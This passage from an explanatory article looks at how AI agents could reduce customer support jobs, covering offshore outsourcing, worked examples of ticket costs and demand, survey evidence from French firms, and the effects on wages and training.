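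The Bureau also expects about 340,000 openings a year, equal to about 12% of the occupation's workforce, nearly all to replace people who leave the occupation. If employers refilled none of those jobs, the occupation would shrink by half in five to six years without any layoffs. A complete hiring freeze is unlikely, but support jobs could still disappear quickly while layoff figures stayed low.

Many support jobs are in a different country from the company that decides whether to hire. If an American software firm decides not to hire 200 people through a contractor in Manila, the missing jobs don't appear in American data. They show up, if anywhere, as slower growth in the Philippines, where the outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024.

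Philippine employment was still growing then, but job growth at India's outsourcing firms had already slowed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that they added about 130,000 workers in 2022–23 but fewer than 17,000 in each of the next two years. AI probably explains only part of the slowdown, because it began when chatbots still made too many mistakes to replace most agents. It also came after the pandemic had led companies to hire unusually large numbers of people.

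Low wages give these workers some protection, because replacing a person who costs $3 a ticket with an AI that costs $1 saves much less than replacing one who costs $40. But outsourcing firms tend to get the routine questions, which AI handles best, and their clients can end a contract without dismissing anyone themselves.

### From one company's avoided hires to fewer jobs

Someone could take the SpaceXSI case as evidence that AI will reduce the number of support jobs everywhere. The argument depends on four claims:

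- The company would really have hired the people.
- AI is the reason it didn't.
- Demand for support won't grow enough to make up for the lost jobs.
- Other companies can do the same.

SpaceXSI might not have made all 200 hires, since that number is a forecast that managers never had to act on. Instead of hiring, companies can make customers wait longer, offer less free support or send people to a forum. Suppose a company's growth would require 50 more support workers at $2,000 a week each, or $5.2 million a year. Without AI, its managers might have hired only 20 and accepted slower replies. If AI did the work of all 50, it would have replaced 20 jobs, and the work of the other 30 would be extra service that customers would not otherwise have received.

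The effect on jobs also depends on where the new customers come from. If they are new to this kind of product, avoiding the hires means support jobs grow more slowly. If they switched from a competitor, that competitor gets fewer tickets and may need fewer people. In the past, those jobs would have moved to the new company along with the customers, but with AI they may disappear.

The claim that AI made the difference is easier to accept for the industry than for Grok Bot. Cursor already had AI agents and research tools, so only the improvement over those tools can be attributed to Grok Bot. That distinction doesn't matter to someone looking for a support job, because the older tools were AI too. But other changes can also save work, such as merging two teams or fixing a confusing billing page. In the national data, interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation because they rose just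 before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the payroll result almost unchanged, although the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and may not fit the latest increases well.

The best objection to the argument is that cheaper support leads companies to offer more of it. A company that answered only paying customers could start answering everyone, add a phone line or help new users set up the product, and people would do some of that work.

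The increase would have to be very large, though. Suppose the share of tickets that AI resolves rises from 60% to 80%. People then handle 20 of every 100 tickets instead of 40, so the number of tickets must double to keep the same number of people busy. If a ticket costs $0.25 when AI resolves it and $10 when a person does, the average cost falls from $4.15 to $2.20. If tickets doubled, the company would spend slightly more on support than it did at 60%. If they rose by 37% instead, people would handle about 27 tickets for every 40 they used to, nearly a third fewer.

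The additional tickets may also be too simple to save jobs. When answers are instant, customers ask small questions they wouldn't have asked a person, and AI can resolve most of those. Employment depends on growth in difficult tickets, and new products could provide some. For example, a customer whose bot deleted a folder has a harder problem than one who forgot a password. Klarna's experience suggests that the effect on employment can be small, since the company directly hired only a few people while its AI's workload grew.

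Lower prices could increase demand for support by attracting more customers. Genre and Parpais (2026) analyzed a survey of about 7,000 French firms that regularly take part in a Banque de France business survey. The firms didn't expect AI to significantly lower their selling prices over the next three years, though they expected it to make them more productive and moderately reduce employment. If companies keep the savings as profit, customers have no new reason to buy more.

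The same survey gives reason to doubt that every company can copy SpaceXSI. At the start of 2026, 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains. The most common main obstacle to using more AI, named by 38%, was a lack of uses for it. The results may be better in support, since the survey covered every kind of work and support is one of the more obvious uses for AI.

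Most companies also lack customers as technical as SpaceXSI's and engineers who can build a similar bot. A furniture store could buy an AI agent from a company like Intercom instead of building one. Setting up the agent still takes work, and a small store may have too few support tickets to justify the effort. This obstacle will probably shrink as models improve and suppliers make their products easier to install.

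The argument that AI will reduce the number of support jobs is fairly strong. AI already resolves many routine tickets, and demand would have to grow enormously to keep all the agents busy. The argument that AI will reduce jobs across the whole economy is much weaker, because people who don't become support agents can do other work. DG Trésor also points out that AI makes some workers more productive, which can lead companies to hire more of them.

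### If people keep only the hard cases

When AI takes the easy tickets, the remaining job needs more skill, which could raise pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, argue that a technology's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes. If it takes over the simple parts, fewer people do the job, but those who remain may earn more. Wages may fall if it takes over the expert parts, because more people can do what is left.

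Support includes both routine tasks and difficult ones. An AI that resets passwords leaves the difficult investigations to people. Cursor's research tools, however, also do much of the investigating, and the engineer decides whether to send the result. That decision still requires knowledge, but a company might eventually pay less for someone who mostly approves finished work.

So far, wages have changed little. The payroll study found only small differences in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, including for new hires. It didn't measure bonuses or overtime, which may matter in call centers. Companies also often avoid changing salaries for years. For now, employers seem to be adjusting hiring more than pay.

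Hard cases also take longer and are more likely to involve angry customers. An agent who used to handle 50 mixed tickets a week might finish only 20 hard ones, and a manager who still counted tickets would think the agent had slowed down. Easy tickets gave agents a rest between arguments about money. The AI assistant in the 2023 study reduced resignations, but it might not do so as well in a job made up entirely of disputes.

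Training may be the hardest problem. Beginners have usually learned a product by answering simple questions before taking on cases where the documentation was wrong or two systems showed conflicting information. If AI answers all the simple questions, a company may need people for the difficult ones but have no obvious way to train them.

The company could reserve some easy tickets for trainees. At $10 a ticket for a person and $0.25 for AI, having a new employee answer 1,000 of them would cost an extra $9,750. That's small compared with a year's salary, but the company may lose its investment if the employee leaves for a competitor that doesn't train anyone. Trainees could instead check a sample of the AI's replies, which someone has to do anyway. They would have to investigate some cases before seeing the AI's answer, or they might only learn to agree with it.

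People who can't get a first job in support will also find it hard to move into other work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. Office and administrative work, which includes customer service, is one of the main areas of decline. Only about one in seven of the 11 million could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, whereas many people have started in customer support with a high school diploma and a few weeks of training.
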